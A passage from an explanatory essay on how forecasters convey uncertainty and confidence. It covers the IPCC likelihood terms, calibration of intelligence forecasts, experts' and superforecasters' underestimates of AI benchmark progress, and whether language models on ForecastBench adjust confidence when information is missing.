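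"Low confidence" could describe both the second and third rows, even though the owner of the box coin needs to toss it and the beginner needs to find an expert. The third column matters most to someone deciding whether to act or wait, and is close to the resilience that Lewis wants forecasters to report. That column is also the easiest to check afterwards, by comparing how far a forecast moved with how far the forecaster expected it to move.

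Friedman and Zeckhauser tested their proposal in two experiments. Each of the three kinds of information affected how national security professionals judged proposed actions, and people with little forecasting experience could tell the three apart when they made political forecasts. This suggests that readers and writers can use the distinctions, though it doesn't show that doing so improves their decisions.

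The IPCC's fifth assessment attaches likelihood terms only to findings with high or very high confidence, unless it states otherwise, so readers seldom see a probability that rests on little evidence. David Budescu and colleagues reported in 2014 that people in 24 countries took these terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical probabilities beside the terms brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

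*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* examined 2,013 forecasts from intelligence reports after converting phrases such as "likely" into numbers. The forecasts were well calibrated and distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't, but they were underconfident. Events that analysts called likely happened more often than the phrase implied. Analysts may be giving less extreme probabilities when the evidence seems thin. If so, a reader who discounts the forecast again because of its low confidence rating would count the same doubt twice.

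### Forecasting AI progress

Good calibration on elections and wars may not carry over to a subject with little history to learn from. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped to found, asked 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 80 experts to forecast long-term risks to humanity and AI progress over the next few years. The table shows the average probability each group gave to outcomes that had occurred by the summer of 2025. The first three rows cover scores on standard tests of language models.

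| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters, who had the best records elsewhere, did so by more. The four outcomes were not independent, because faster progress in AI would make all of them more likely. In that way they resembled several tosses of one coin from the box. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures a chance of about 1 in 500. But a forecaster who thought there was a 10% chance of very fast progress could reasonably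 have given each outcome about 10%, and would then have been surprised once, by the speed of progress, rather than four times.

The results therefore show the limits of a track record, though they don't prove that the superforecasters reasoned badly. Hundreds of resolved questions about politics can establish that events a forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, but they can't establish that the forecaster will be as well calibrated in a new field where one shared assumption, such as how quickly models improve, decides most of the answers. A forecaster could show this dependence by also giving the probabilities they would assign if progress turned out to be fast.

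### Language models as forecasters

Language models now make forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which continually adds questions about events that have not happened yet, so that models cannot have memorised the answers. In October 2025 superforecasters still led, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. That comparison predates the strong models of late 2026, so models can now forecast at least this well.

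A good Brier score doesn't show whether a model becomes more cautious when it lacks information. To test this, a researcher could ask the model the same question with and without an important news report and compare the forecasts. A cautious forecast can be far from 50%. Suppose governments of a certain kind fall in 5% of years, and a report of a cabinet split justifies raising the estimate to 40%. A model that hasn't seen the report should forecast about 5%. A forecast of 50% would look humble, but it would be worse than one that took no account of missing information. Equal probabilities make sense only for a forecaster who also knows no relevant frequency.

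Evidence from questions that already have answers is mixed. The model that Kadavath and colleagues tested was more confident when it had a relevant article, but the reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested often invented facts missing from a question. Neither finding shows how models handle forecasts, where some information is always missing and a model must judge which gaps matter. A model could make the same mistake as the participants in the studies by Walters and colleagues, basing its confidence on the information it was given without considering what was missing. Researchers could easily try the prompt from those studies on a model, but they would also need to check whether confidence fell only on the questions where it had been too high.
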